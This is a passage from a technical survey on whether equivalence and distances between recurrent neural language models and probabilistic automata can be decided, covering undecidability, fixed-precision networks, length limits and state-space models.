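If the update includes a ReLU, it is no longer safe to stop when no new direction appears. Suppose one unit's new value is ReLU(u − v). This value is 1 when (u, v) is (1, 0) and 0 when it is (0, 1), but for their sum, (1, 1), it is 0 rather than 1. A vector that is a combination of earlier ones can therefore lead to vectors that are not combinations of their successors. The hidden vectors of N units still have at most N independent directions, but this no longer limits what happens on longer strings.

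The method fails if the output has even a single ReLU, although the hidden units are linear. The list of hidden vectors is still complete, but the final check on those vectors can miss a difference. For example, suppose the network that counts letters outputs ReLU(n − 5), where n is the number of letters. Both vectors on its list give 0, as do all strings of up to five letters, but aaaaaa gives 1.

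No other algorithm can fill this gap, because the problem is undecidable. Let linear second-order units hold the state probabilities of a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), and let the network output ReLU(p − c), where p is the PFA's acceptance probability and c is a threshold. The network outputs 0 on every string if and only if the PFA accepts no string with probability above c. Checking whether the network is equivalent to the automaton that gives every string weight 0 therefore solves the emptiness problem for PFAs, which is undecidable. With Rote's seven-state PFAs, equivalence is undecidable even for networks with seven linear hidden units and one ReLU at the output.

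## Measuring how far apart a network and an automaton are

No algorithm can compute the exact distance between every ReLU language model and every PDFA. However, a user of an extracted automaton may only need to know that the distance is below some tolerance c. Whether an algorithm can establish this depends on the choice of distance and on whether the network is consistent.

### Four distances

Let f(w) and g(w) be the weights that two language models give to the string w.

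- The Chebyshev distance is the largest value of |f(w) − g(w)| for any string w.
- The L1 distance is the sum of |f(w) − g(w)| over all strings.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of (f(w) − g(w))² over all strings.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the total weights that the models give to any one set of strings.

For consistent models, the total variation distance is half the L1 distance. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, points out that it is useful for verification because it limits how much the probability of any kind of output can differ between the two models. If the distance is at most 0.01, a user could calculate how often the automaton generates a forbidden string, and the network's rate would differ by at most one percentage point.

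A small Chebyshev distance is weak evidence that two models are similar, because it only limits the error on each single string. Suppose one PDFA generates all 20-bit strings with an even number of 1s, each with the same probability, and another does the same for an odd number of 1s. The two PDFAs have no string in common, yet their Chebyshev distance is only 2^-19, or about 0.000002.

| Distance | Value for the two PDFAs |
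|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 2^−19, about 0.000002 |
| L2 | 2^−9, about 0.002 |
| L1 | 2, the largest possible value |
| Total variation | 1, the largest possible value |

In any consistent model, the weights of all strings add up to 1, so most long strings have tiny weights. These weights can be completely wrong without increasing the Chebyshev distance much. The L2 distance has the same weakness. If D is the Chebyshev distance between two consistent models, their L2 distance is between D and √(2D), because the two weights of any string differ by at most D and the absolute differences add up to at most 2.

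The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models is infinite if the first can generate a string that the second cannot, as de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof (2014) note in *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*. A softmax network gives every string a positive weight, so its divergence from any automaton that rules out at least one string is infinite.

### Listing strings until little weight is left

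Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the Chebyshev problem for a consistent network and a consistent PFA becomes decidable with a tolerance, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether the distance is greater than c for any c above 0. The algorithm goes through strings in order of length and adds up each model's weights, as in the search for the strings in a consistent model's cut-point language. If the two weights of some string differ by more than c, the answer is yes. If no such string is found by the time both totals reach 1 − c, the answer is no, because every remaining string has a weight of at most c in both models, so its two weights can't differ by more than c.

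For example, the search can compare the network built from a machine that halts at step 3 with the one-state automaton that stops with probability 1/2. With c = 0.02, it ends at aaa, where the weights differ by 1/48, or about 0.021. With c = 0.025, it continues to aaaaa. The unchecked strings then have a total weight of 1/64 in the automaton and 1/48 in the network, both below 0.025, so the search returns no after six strings.

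The same procedure approximates the total variation distance. Once both totals reach 1 − c, the remaining strings can add at most c to the distance.

If c is 0, the question becomes the equivalence problem, and the search never ends for equivalent models. de la Higuera and colleagues show that the same is true of probabilistic context-free grammars, for which an algorithm can compare the Chebyshev distance with every tolerance except 0. They also show how to compute the exact distance between two models that are known to differ. The search finds a string on which the weights differ by some amount p, then continues until the total weight of the unlisted strings in each model is less than p. The largest difference must then be among the strings already listed. So for consistent ReLU networks, the exact distance is uncomputable only because no algorithm can always detect a distance of 0.

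Marzouk and de la Higuera state their theorem for any computable activation function, but their definition requires the function to map rational numbers to rational numbers, which the sigmoid and tanh do not. For these functions, an algorithm can still compute the distance to within any chosen error, but it may not be able to determine whether a distance that looks equal to c is slightly larger.

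### Why the network has to be consistent

Because consistency is undecidable for ReLU language models, a user cannot always tell in advance whether the listing procedure will finish. No other procedure can do without this condition either, because the network that Chen and colleagues used to prove consistency undecidable gives some string a weight above 0.25 if the simulated machine M halts, and no string a weight above 0.12 otherwise.

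We can compare this network with a one-state PDFA that stops with probability 0.01 at each step and therefore gives every string a weight of at most 0.01. The Chebyshev distance between them is above 0.24 if M halts and at most 0.12 if it does not. An algorithm that estimated the distance to within 0.05 for all networks, consistent or not, would solve the halting problem.

The search can take extremely long even for networks known to be consistent. The network just described is consistent whenever M halts, but its heaviest string has more letters than M takes steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that no computable function of a network's size limits the length of its heaviest string. If M is the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps, and the network makes one update per machine step, only one string has a weight above 0.2, and it has about 141.5 million letters. The search has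 to reach that string to find that the distance from the PDFA is more than 0.2.

PFAs cannot postpone their heaviest strings in this way. From every state, a short path leads to a state where the automaton can stop. If the automaton has Q states and its smallest non-zero probability is p, it has a probability of at least p^Q of stopping within any Q predictions. Kiefer uses this to show that strings of kQ letters or more have a total weight of at most (1 − p^Q)^k. With two states and a smallest probability of 1/4, strings of 148 letters or more have a total weight below 0.01.

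A similar argument works for networks whose hidden values have fixed limits, such as those with saturated linear, sigmoid or tanh units. These limits also bound the scores, so the probability of stopping at each step never falls below a positive number that we can compute from the weights, and the network is always consistent. Suppose such a network reads a two-letter alphabet, and neither letter's score ever exceeds the end marker's by more than 5. It then stops with probability at least 1/(1 + 2e⁵), about 1/298, at every step, and strings of up to 1,370 letters have at least 99% of the total probability. We therefore know in advance where the search can stop, but there are about 2^1371 strings up to that length.

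### From logical formulas to distances

Marzouk and de la Higuera also study the problem with a limit on length, where the task is to decide whether any string of at most N letters has weights that differ by more than c. They prove that this is NP-hard by reduction from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. A string of n bits can encode an assignment to n variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

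From a formula with k clauses, they build a PFA whose weights depend on how many clauses a string makes true. As it emits the first bit, the PFA picks one clause at random, and its states then keep track of whether the bits so far make that clause true. The construction has a parameter ε, and for ε = 1/10 the probabilities are as follows:

- Normally, the PFA emits 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2.
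- After exactly n bits, if the chosen clause is true, it stops with probability 0.8 and emits each bit with probability 0.1. If it continues, it behaves normally from then on.

(The printed version gives the start state twice as many moves as its probabilities allow, which is easy to correct.)

The network in the proof has two hidden units, which are always 0, so its scores are constant, at 1 for each bit and 0 for the end marker. The base-2 softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.4 for each bit and 0.2 for the end marker. A string of m bits therefore gets the weight 0.2 · 0.4^m, whatever the bits are.

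The two models agree on all strings of fewer than n bits. For three variables and two clauses, they give these weights to a string of three bits:

| Clauses the string makes true | PFA | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0320 | 0.0128 | 0.0192 |
| 2 | 0.0512 | 0.0128 | 0.0384 |

On longer strings the difference is at most 0.00384. The Chebyshev distance is therefore 0.0384 if some choice makes both clauses true, and 0.0192 if every choice makes at most one true. For example, the string 010 makes both of these clauses true:

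(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃).

Two clauses can always both be true if each has three different variables, but they can conflict if variables repeat within a clause, as in (x₁ or x₁ or x₁) and (not x₁ or not x₁ or not x₁).

Deciding whether the distance is above 0.03 therefore solves 3-SAT for these formulas. In general, the distance is 0.6 · 0.4ⁿ times the largest fraction of clauses that can be true at once. Marzouk sets the threshold between the distances for k − 1 and k true clauses.

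### Which of the two models makes the problem hard

The network in this proof ignores its input and is equivalent to a one-state PDFA. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that the theorem extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with fixed precision, since these can ignore their input too. Because the network ignores its input, the proof shows nothing about how hard it is to analyse a trained network. The hardness comes from the nondeterministic PFA, which adds up the weights of k different paths for each string.

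Replacing the PFA with a PDFA makes this comparison easy. The network's weights depend only on length, so we only need to find the PDFA's heaviest and lightest string of each length. Each string has at most one path through a PDFA, so an algorithm can find the heaviest and lightest paths of each length by extending those of the previous length.

The problem becomes hard again when the network uses its input. Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a consistent network gives any string of at most polynomial length a weight above c. They take a system of linear inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1 and build a network that gives a string a weight above c only if its bits satisfy every inequality.

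Finding the largest weight a consistent network gives to any string of up to N letters can be reduced to comparing the network with a PDFA. Let the PDFA generate a single string of N + 1 letters with probability 1. It then gives weight 0 to every string of up to N letters, so the largest difference on those strings is the network's largest weight. Comparing consistent networks with PDFAs up to a given length is therefore also NP-hard, although finding a PDFA's heaviest string is only a shortest-path problem.

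### Large and small tolerances

The threshold in the 3-SAT proof shrinks exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 variables, all the relevant differences are below 10^−20. If the tolerance is much larger than this, the search does not have to try every string.

The probability that a model's output begins with a given prefix is at least the probability of any string with that prefix. In each model, the probabilities of all prefixes of the same length add up to at most 1, so at most 1/c prefixes of that length can have probability c or more. A search can drop every prefix whose probability is below c in both models, because no string that begins with it can differ in probability by more than c between them. With c = 0.001, the search keeps at most 2,000 prefixes of each length, 1,000 from each model. For the two-letter network above, that is fewer than 3 million prefixes up to length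 1,370, instead of about 2^1371 strings. Chen and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind, developed for PFAs, carry over to RNNs with a limit on length. They resemble beam search, the usual heuristic for finding likely outputs of a language model.

Checking the Chebyshev distance is practical for moderate tolerances and lengths, but it effectively compares the models only on their most probable strings. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, if both models give every 50-letter string a weight below 0.001, the check skips all of those strings, including any on which the automaton is badly wrong. A tolerance small enough to cover them makes the search exponential again.

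### Distances between two probabilistic automata

For two PFAs, the L2 distance is easy to compute because squaring removes the need for absolute values. The sum of (f(w) − g(w))² equals

Σ f(w)² − 2 Σ f(w)g(w) + Σ g(w)².

The middle sum, Σ f(w)g(w), is the probability that the two automata independently generate the same string, and the other sums are the corresponding probabilities for two independent copies of one automaton. An algorithm can compute each sum by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pair of states.

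For example, suppose f stops with probability 1/2 at each step and g with probability 1/3, and both otherwise emit an a. Let x be the probability that they generate the same string. Either both stop at the first step, with probability 1/6, or both emit an a, with probability 1/3, and start again. So x = 1/6 + x/3, which gives x = 1/4. The sums of f² and g² over all strings are 1/3 and 1/5. The squared distance is therefore 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 1/30, and the L2 distance is about 0.18.

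Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi, in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, extended this method from squares to any fixed even power, still in polynomial time. With odd powers, the absolute value remains, so the sum depends on which automaton gives each string more weight. Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001), in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*, proved that the L1 and Chebyshev distances are NP-hard to compute, and that the probability of the most likely string is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Cortes and colleagues proved NP-hardness for all odd powers by encoding the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a graph.

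Cortes and colleagues conjectured that the Chebyshev distance and the distances with odd powers are undecidable. The conjecture is false for the Chebyshev distance, because an algorithm can decide whether two PFAs are equivalent, and if they are not, the method of de la Higuera and colleagues computes the exact distance.

For the L1 distance, Kiefer confirmed one version of the conjecture: no algorithm can decide whether the total variation distance between two PFAs is greater than a given threshold. His reduction starts from the emptiness problem for a reactive PFA A. It builds two generative models, P and Q, which both produce a random string w at the same rate and then add a final mark:

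- P adds "+" or "blank", each with probability 1/2.
- Q runs A on w and adds "+" if A accepts and "−" if it rejects.

Q gives w followed by "+" a higher probability than P does if and only if A accepts w with probability above 1/2. If A accepts no string with probability above 1/2, the set whose probability under P exceeds its probability under Q by the most contains all strings that end in "+" or "blank". P always generates a string from this set, so the total variation distance equals the probability that Q generates a string ending in "−", which an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. If A does accept some w with probability above 1/2, removing w followed by "+" from the set makes the difference larger. The distance therefore exceeds the probability that Q's string ends in "−" if and only if A accepts some string with probability above 1/2.

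Kiefer left open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance between two PFAs is at least a given threshold, rather than strictly greater than it. With a threshold of 0, the "greater than" question is whether the two PFAs differ, which is easy to decide. For a ReLU network and a PDFA, even whether they differ is undecidable.

Kiefer gives an algorithm that approximates the total variation distance between two PFAs to any given number of digits, using polynomial memory. He also proves that this task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. He knew of no such hardness result for PDFAs.

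A rough estimate of the distance takes much less computation if the models generate only short strings. Kiefer's sampling method draws strings from each model and counts how often the other model gives the string a higher probability. About 4,800 strings from each model are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with probability 99%. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many strings. The method uses only samples and their probabilities, so it also works for a network and an automaton, as long as both usually generate short strings.

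### Error bounds for an extracted automaton

Limiting the error of each prediction also limits the total variation distance between the two models. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, after any string, between the next-symbol probabilities of the network and the extracted PDFA. If the network is consistent and generates strings of L letters on average, the distance between the two models is at most δ(L + 1). The proof is to generate one string from each model, with their random choices made to agree as often as possible. While the strings still agree, each prediction makes them differ with probability at most δ, and the network makes L + 1 predictions on average. With δ = 0.001 and L = 20, the bound is 0.021.

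No algorithm can find the best δ for every ReLU network, because in the family of networks used to prove the equivalence problem undecidable, the best δ is 1/6 if the simulated machine halts and 0 otherwise. The bound also holds if δ is the average error over the predictions that the network makes while generating strings. A wrong prediction after a string that the network almost never generates then has little effect on δ.

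Methods that extract WFAs rather than PDFAs raise a further difficulty. In their overview of work up to 2020, Marzouk and de la Higuera describe a spectral learning method by Ayache and colleagues, which builds a WFA by factorising a matrix of string weights. They also describe a regression method by Okudono and colleagues for comparing a WFA with a network, and note that it has no theoretical guarantee.

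A WFA from a spectral method may give some strings negative weights, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a WFA does so. If weights can be negative, the stopping rule in the listing procedure for the Chebyshev distance no longer works. A running total close to 1 does not show that the remaining weights are small, because they could include large positive and negative weights that cancel.

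## Fixed precision and bounded length: decidable but expensive

The undecidability proofs for recurrent networks all rely on hidden values with unlimited precision. Real hardware rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, so a common objection is that the theorems do not apply to networks that people run. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* adds that a person can design weights that pack a Turing machine's tape into single hidden values, but gradient descent is unlikely to find them. The objection also covers analogue hardware, because noise in the hidden values reduces a recurrent network to at most the power of a finite automaton, according to Šíma (2008) in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*.

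Decidability depends on the rounding. Šíma (2021) notes in *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* that networks are Turing-complete even if only three of their units hold rational numbers of unlimited length and all others output 0 or 1.

### A rounded network is a finite automaton

If an RNN has D hidden numbers of k bits each, it has 2^(kD) possible hidden vectors, and each input symbol sends each vector to exactly one next vector. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, conclude that such an RNN is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states.

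| Hidden numbers | Bits per number | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 8 | 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 128 | 16 | 2^2048, about 3 × 10^616 |

This automaton can differ from the network in exact arithmetic. For example, the two-unit ReLU network that accepts strings with equally many a's and b's has no equivalent DFA in exact arithmetic, because the difference it stores between the two counts can grow without bound. In standard 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The stored difference therefore stops growing there, and the rounded network is a DFA with 33,554,433 reachable states. It wrongly accepts 20,000,000 a's followed by 16,777,216 b's.

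The order of operations also affects the result. In the same format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Bergsträßer and colleagues warn that results about fixed precision therefore assume a fixed order of evaluation. The same weights may define different automata on two processors that evaluate in different orders, and a proof of equivalence for one need not hold for the other.

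Once the rounding rules are fixed, equivalence is decidable by the product construction for two DFAs. If the given DFA has n states and differs from the network on some string, the shortest such string has at most 2^(kD) + n − 2 symbols. If the network's state consists of 10 numbers of 8 bits each and the DFA has two states, there are up to 2^81 pairs of states. A program that checks a billion pairs per second could take 77 million years.

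### Checking equivalence with little memory

Listing all the pairs can also take an enormous amount of memory, but an algorithm doesn't have to list them. It can guess a distinguishing string one symbol at a time and forget each symbol after using it. It only has to store

- the network's current hidden vector, in kD bits,
- the DFA's current state, in about log₂ n bits,
- a step counter that runs up to n · 2^(kD), in about kD + log₂ n bits.

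If the network and the DFA give different answers, the algorithm reports a difference. If the counter reaches its limit, the algorithm stops following that sequence of guesses. This is safe because a shortest distinguishing string never visits the same pair twice. In the example with 10 numbers of 8 bits, the algorithm needs 162 bits, plus the weights and some working space for one update.

A real computer cannot guess, but a 1970 theorem by Walter Savitch shows that systematic search can replace guessing if the memory is roughly squared. To check whether one pair can lead to another within 2^i steps, the search tries every pair as a midpoint. For each midpoint, it checks the first half of the path and then the second, reusing the same memory. In the example, this takes about 81 levels of search with 81 bits for each midpoint, or less than a kilobyte. The search takes far longer than before,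 because trying up to 2^81 midpoints at each of 81 levels can take more than 2^6,600 steps.

Because this search is deterministic, it also confirms equivalence when it finds no difference, so the equivalence problem for fixed-precision RNNs and DFAs is in PSPACE. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that nondeterministic algorithms with limited memory can also confirm that no path exists, by counting the reachable configurations.

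The procedure also works for consistent language models if it compares predictions instead of answers. Two consistent models give every string the same weight exactly when they make the same prediction after every prefix they can generate.

The memory is polynomial only if the input size grows with k, as it does when k is written in unary. Bergsträßer and colleagues measure an RNN's size this way. In decimal, a precision of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but the hidden vector would take millions of bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, think unary is more realistic for a network already running on its hardware, because the number of bits then corresponds to the size of real registers. An imported network may come with its precision written in decimal.

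Alsmann and colleagues also show that some verification problems remain hard with rounding. For feed-forward networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others, both in exact rational arithmetic and with quantised weights, which have a fixed number of bits. Rounding makes a much bigger difference for recurrent networks because, without it, their hidden values can keep growing as the string gets longer.

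### Why equivalence is PSPACE-hard

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so each hidden value is one bit. Emptiness is PSPACE-hard even for networks of these units.

The proof can start from a Turing machine that may use only the tape cells that hold its input. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether such a machine accepts a given input, as Carral and Krötzsch (2017), in *Complexity Theory Exercise 5*, ask students to show. Suppose the machine has five control states, two tape symbols and 100 cells. A network can simulate it with

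- 200 units for the tape, one for each cell and symbol,
- 500 units for the head, one for each cell and control state,
- 1,000 units that detect the next move, one for each cell, control state and symbol,
- 200 units that preserve the symbols in cells away from the head.

The input alphabet has one letter, and each letter triggers one update. In the first update of each machine step, the last two groups read the tape and head units. In the second, the tape and head units take their new values from those groups. An output unit switches to 1 when the machine enters its accepting state.

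The network accepts some string if and only if the machine accepts its input. The number of units grows linearly with the number of cells, so the reduction takes polynomial time. Emptiness is therefore PSPACE-hard, and so is equivalence with the one-state automaton that rejects everything. Comparing a language model with a one-state PDFA is also PSPACE-hard, by the same construction with the output unit's value used as the score for the letter a.

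In *Theory of Neuromata*, Šíma and Wiedermann (1998) proved that emptiness is PSPACE-complete for finite networks of threshold units, and derived the same result for equivalence between two such networks. Emptiness remains PSPACE-complete for Hopfield networks, in which the weight between any two units is the same in both directions, even though these networks recognise only a proper subclass of the regular languages.

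The halting problem for networks shows a similar contrast between fixed and unlimited precision. Šíma's 2008 survey cites a 1994 proof by Patrik Floréen and Pekka Orponen that deciding whether a network with binary states stops on a given input is PSPACE-complete. With rational weights and hidden values of unlimited length, the problem is undecidable even for 25 units, a result he credits to Piotr Indyk.

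### What PSPACE-completeness means for one trained network

PSPACE-completeness describes how the time and memory needed in the worst case grow with the size of the network and the DFA. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P equals PSPACE. Almost all complexity theorists expect these classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

Assuming that NP and PSPACE differ, short proofs of equivalence also don't always exist. For any proof system whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time, some networks are equivalent to a small DFA but have no polynomial-length proof of it.

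These results do not show that a particular trained network is hard to check. The networks in the hardness proof simulate Turing machines, and training may rarely produce anything like them. PSPACE-complete problems arise routinely in hardware and software verification, and programs often solve them by using formulas to describe large sets of states instead of listing them. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose trying such symbolic methods on transformers, whose verification problems are even harder.

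A small network can still be impossible to check by testing. A 64-bit binary counter takes about 200 threshold units, three for each bit and one for the output. If the output unit switches to 1 only when all 64 bits are 1, the shortest string that the network accepts has more than 3 × 10^19 letters. Reading this string at a million letters per second would take over a million years. On all shorter strings, the network gives the same answers as the automaton that rejects everything. But anyone who recognised the counter in the weights could see at once that the network and this automaton are not equivalent.

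### Exact arithmetic with a limit on length

Another way to avoid undecidability is to keep exact arithmetic but compare the network and the automaton only on strings of up to m symbols. There are finitely many such strings, so the problem is decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this problem is EXP-hard for ReLU language models and PDFAs, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The proof reuses the network from the undecidability theorem. This network agrees with the one-state PDFA on all strings of up to m letters if and only if the simulated machine M does not halt within the corresponding number of steps. Deciding whether a machine halts within a given number of steps is EXP-complete when that number is written in binary.

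The reason is that any problem in EXP has a Turing machine that solves it within 2^p steps, where p is polynomial in the input size. We can change this machine so that it halts only if the answer is "yes", build the network for it, and choose m large enough to cover 2^p steps. In binary, m has only slightly more than p digits, so the whole translation takes polynomial time.

The hardness comes from writing the length bound in binary. The number 10^30 takes only 100 binary digits, but running the network on a string of length 10^30 takes 10^30 updates, and its hidden values may grow to a comparable number of bits. The theorem therefore applies when the strings are exponentially longer than the problem's description.

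If the input gives m in unary, the same one-letter comparison between an acceptor and a DFA takes polynomial time, because a program can run both machines on all m + 1 strings.

With two letters, there are 2^(m+1) − 1 strings of length at most m, more than 2 × 10^15 for m = 50. Checking equivalence on these strings is coNP-complete even when m is written in unary. The problem is in coNP because a distinguishing string is a short proof that the two machines differ. It is coNP-hard because the network can simulate a nondeterministic Turing machine, with each input letter determining which of two possible moves the machine makes. The network then accepts some string of at most m letters if and only if some sequence of moves leads the machine to accept in time. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP-complete when the time limit is in unary.

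The same construction shows that the two-letter problem is coNEXP-complete when m is written in binary. coNEXP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. EXP-hardness is therefore only a lower bound on the problem's difficulty for larger alphabets.

Limiting both precision and length gives more combinations. The table compares an acceptor with ReLU or saturated linear units to a DFA. The number of bits, k, is encoded in unary.

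| Hidden numbers | Limit on length | One-letter alphabet | Two-letter alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | none | undecidable | undecidable |
| exact | m in binary | EXP-complete | coNEXP-complete |
| exact | m in unary | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| k bits | none, or m in binary | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| k bits | m in unary | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

With fixed precision, writing m in binary does not make the problem harder, because the memory-saving algorithm already counts up to an exponentially large number of steps.

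### Does finite hardware answer the undecidability theorems?

Equivalence is decidable in principle for fixed-precision networks, and every true equivalence has a finite proof. The proof can list the pairs of states that the two machines reach on the same string and show that the machines agree on each pair. In exact arithmetic, some true equivalences can be unprovable in a given proof system, as with the network that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. With a fixed number of bits, that network cannot store the far end of its tape and no longer carries out the full search, so whether it is equivalent to the one-state automaton does not depend on ZFC's consistency.

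But the same objection also applies to the halting problem for ordinary programs. Halting is decidable for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and no outside input, because the laptop's memory is finite. Yet nobody checks a program by going through all of the roughly 2^69,000,000,000 memory states. Programmers prove that a program halts by understanding how it works, and the limit on memory rarely helps. Listing the states of a network is also impractical when the limit is 2^2048.

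Exact extraction also becomes possible in principle, since an algorithm can list a network's reachable states and minimise the resulting DFA. But the DFA may be too large to write down. Suppose a network has 128 threshold units in a row, where the first copies the current input bit and each of the others copies the previous value of the unit before it. The units hold the last 128 bits. If the last unit is the output, the network accepts the strings whose 128th symbol from the end is 1. The smallest equivalent DFA has 2^128 states, so the limit of 2^(kD) cannot be improved in general, even after minimisation.

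In *Neural Language Acceptors*, Šíma and Wiedermann (1995) prove a similar result for languages given by regular expressions, a compact notation for regular languages. For each n, they describe a language that has a regular expression of length proportional to n and 2ⁿ − 1 prefixes that a machine must tell apart. A network needs only a number of units proportional to n, while a DFA needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 states, which is over a million when n = 20.

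Networks with so many distinguishable states are special, however. Šíma and Wiedermann cite a proof that most DFAs with q states need on the order of √q threshold units if the weights are not too large. A typical DFA with a million states therefore needs on the order of a thousand units, even though twenty bits are enough to number its states. A network of that size can have far more than a million states only if its transitions follow a regular pattern, such as shifting bits or counting.

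A large DFA can also be a worse explanation than an idealised description. The smallest DFA equivalent to the rounded network that compares the numbers of a's and b's has 33,554,433 states. The description "equally many a's and b's" is much easier to understand and is correct on all strings of up to 16 million symbols, even though no DFA recognises the language it describes.

### How many states trained networks reach

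The limit of 2^(kD) counts all possible hidden vectors, but a network may reach only a small fraction of them. The two-unit network for even numbers of 1s reaches three vectors, and the network that compares a's and b's reaches about 33.6 million of its 2^64.

A program can list the reachable vectors by starting from the initial one and applying every input symbol to each new vector. If the list stops growing, the network is exactly a DFA with one state per listed vector, and the program can compare it with any other DFA. The time and memory required depend on the number of vectors reached, so this can work even for networks that can represent an enormous number of vectors. It fails for the 128-bit shift register, which reaches every vector it can represent.

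For trained networks, most of the evidence concerns clusters of hidden vectors. In a conference talk, Weiss (2021) cited a 1989 observation by Axel Cleeremans and colleagues that simple RNNs learning a regular language group their hidden states in a way that resembles an automaton for it. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that most early extraction methods relied on the assumption that these clusters match the states of the smallest DFA. They found the clusters by dividing the space of hidden vectors into equal parts or by using standard algorithms such as k-means. In his thesis, Marzouk still calls the clustering effect a hypothesis.

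Clusters do not limit the number of reachable vectors, because a single cluster can contain a huge number of vectors that differ only in their last bits. Each of these vectors counts as a separate state until someone proves that they behave alike. Samples do not provide a limit either, because the roughly two thousand training strings that van Rossem and Saxe used can lead to at most that many hidden vectors and do not show which others longer strings can reach.

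Rounding itself can make different state vectors identical. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9 and to −1 for inputs below about −9. If a network's weights are large enough to keep every unit's input beyond these thresholds, each unit's value is either 1 or −1 after the first symbol. With 128 units, the limit on the number of states then falls from 2^4096 to about 2^128, which is still far too many to list.

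## State-space models and transformers

Most large language models are now transformers. State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network and an alternative to transformers. The main theorems about checking these architectures concern emptiness, which is a special case of equivalence, so checking equivalence with a DFA is at least as hard. As with RNNs, the results extend to language models and one-state PDFAs if the acceptor's output is used as the score for one symbol.

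### State-space models

A state-space model is a stack of recurrent layers. Each layer updates its hidden vector h by

h_t = G(x_t) h_{t−1} + u(x_t),

where x_t is the layer's current input, G(x_t) is a matrix and u(x_t) is a vector. A feedforward network then computes the layer's output from h_t and x_t, and the next layer takes this output as its input. A time-invariant model uses the same matrix G at every step. In a diagonal model, such as Mamba, G may depend on the input, but only its diagonal entries can be non-zero, so each coordinate of h has its own multiplier.

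The update is linear in h, but the linear algebra that works for weighted automata does not apply because the feedforward networks contain ReLUs. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that emptiness is undecidable even for time-invariant, diagonal models with three layers.

The proof uses two-counter machines. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine ever reaches its final state. Each input symbol represents an action and the state it leads to, so a string is a proposed record of a run. The model accepts a string only if the record is correct and ends in the final state.

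For example, suppose a machine starts in state s, adds 1 to its first counter and moves to state q. In q, it subtracts 1 and stays in q if the counter is positive, and moves to the final state f if the counter is 0. The correct record has three symbols: "add, q", "subtract, q" and "test for zero, f". The model checks it as follows:

1. The first layer keeps the counters. It adds 1 for each "add", subtracts 1 for each "subtract" and changes nothing for a test.
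2. The second layer recovers the previous state, and its feedforward network checks the move. The network outputs 0 if the machine has such a move and the counter allows it, and 1 otherwise.
3. The third layer adds up these error signals. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the last state is f.

If we leave out the second symbol, the zero test happens while the counter is still 1. The error total is then 1, and the model rejects the string.

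To recover the previous state, the second layer has one coordinate for each state of the machine. The coordinate's input x_t is 1 if the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise, and its update is h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t. The four combinations of previous and current input lead to separate ranges:

| Previous input | Current input | Range of h_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
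| 0 | 1 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The gaps between the ranges let a few ReLUs recover the previous input exactly, much as the gaps in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack encoding let a network read the top of a stack.

If the machine has no moves out of its final state, the model accepts exactly one string when the machine halts and none when it runs forever. Its language is regular in both cases, but no algorithm can find an equivalent DFA for every such model.

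This proof needs much less precision than the simulation of a Turing machine's tape. On a string of n symbols, no counter exceeds n, so about log₂ n bits are enough for each counter. The second layer needs only six bits, because its ranges stay separate even after the older inputs are rounded away. Emptiness therefore remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the string's length. Counters of 64 bits would be enough to check every record short enough for a computer to read. The records can be extremely long, however, because two-counter machines are much slower than Turing machines.

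### Limits on length and precision

Emptiness, the problem of deciding whether a model accepts some string, becomes decidable with a fixed limit on string length or on the number of bits. The table gives Alsmann and Lange's results for this problem. NEXP is the counterpart of coNEXP, with proofs for "yes" answers instead of "no" answers.

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
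| none, or about log n bits | undecidable | undecidable |
| length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
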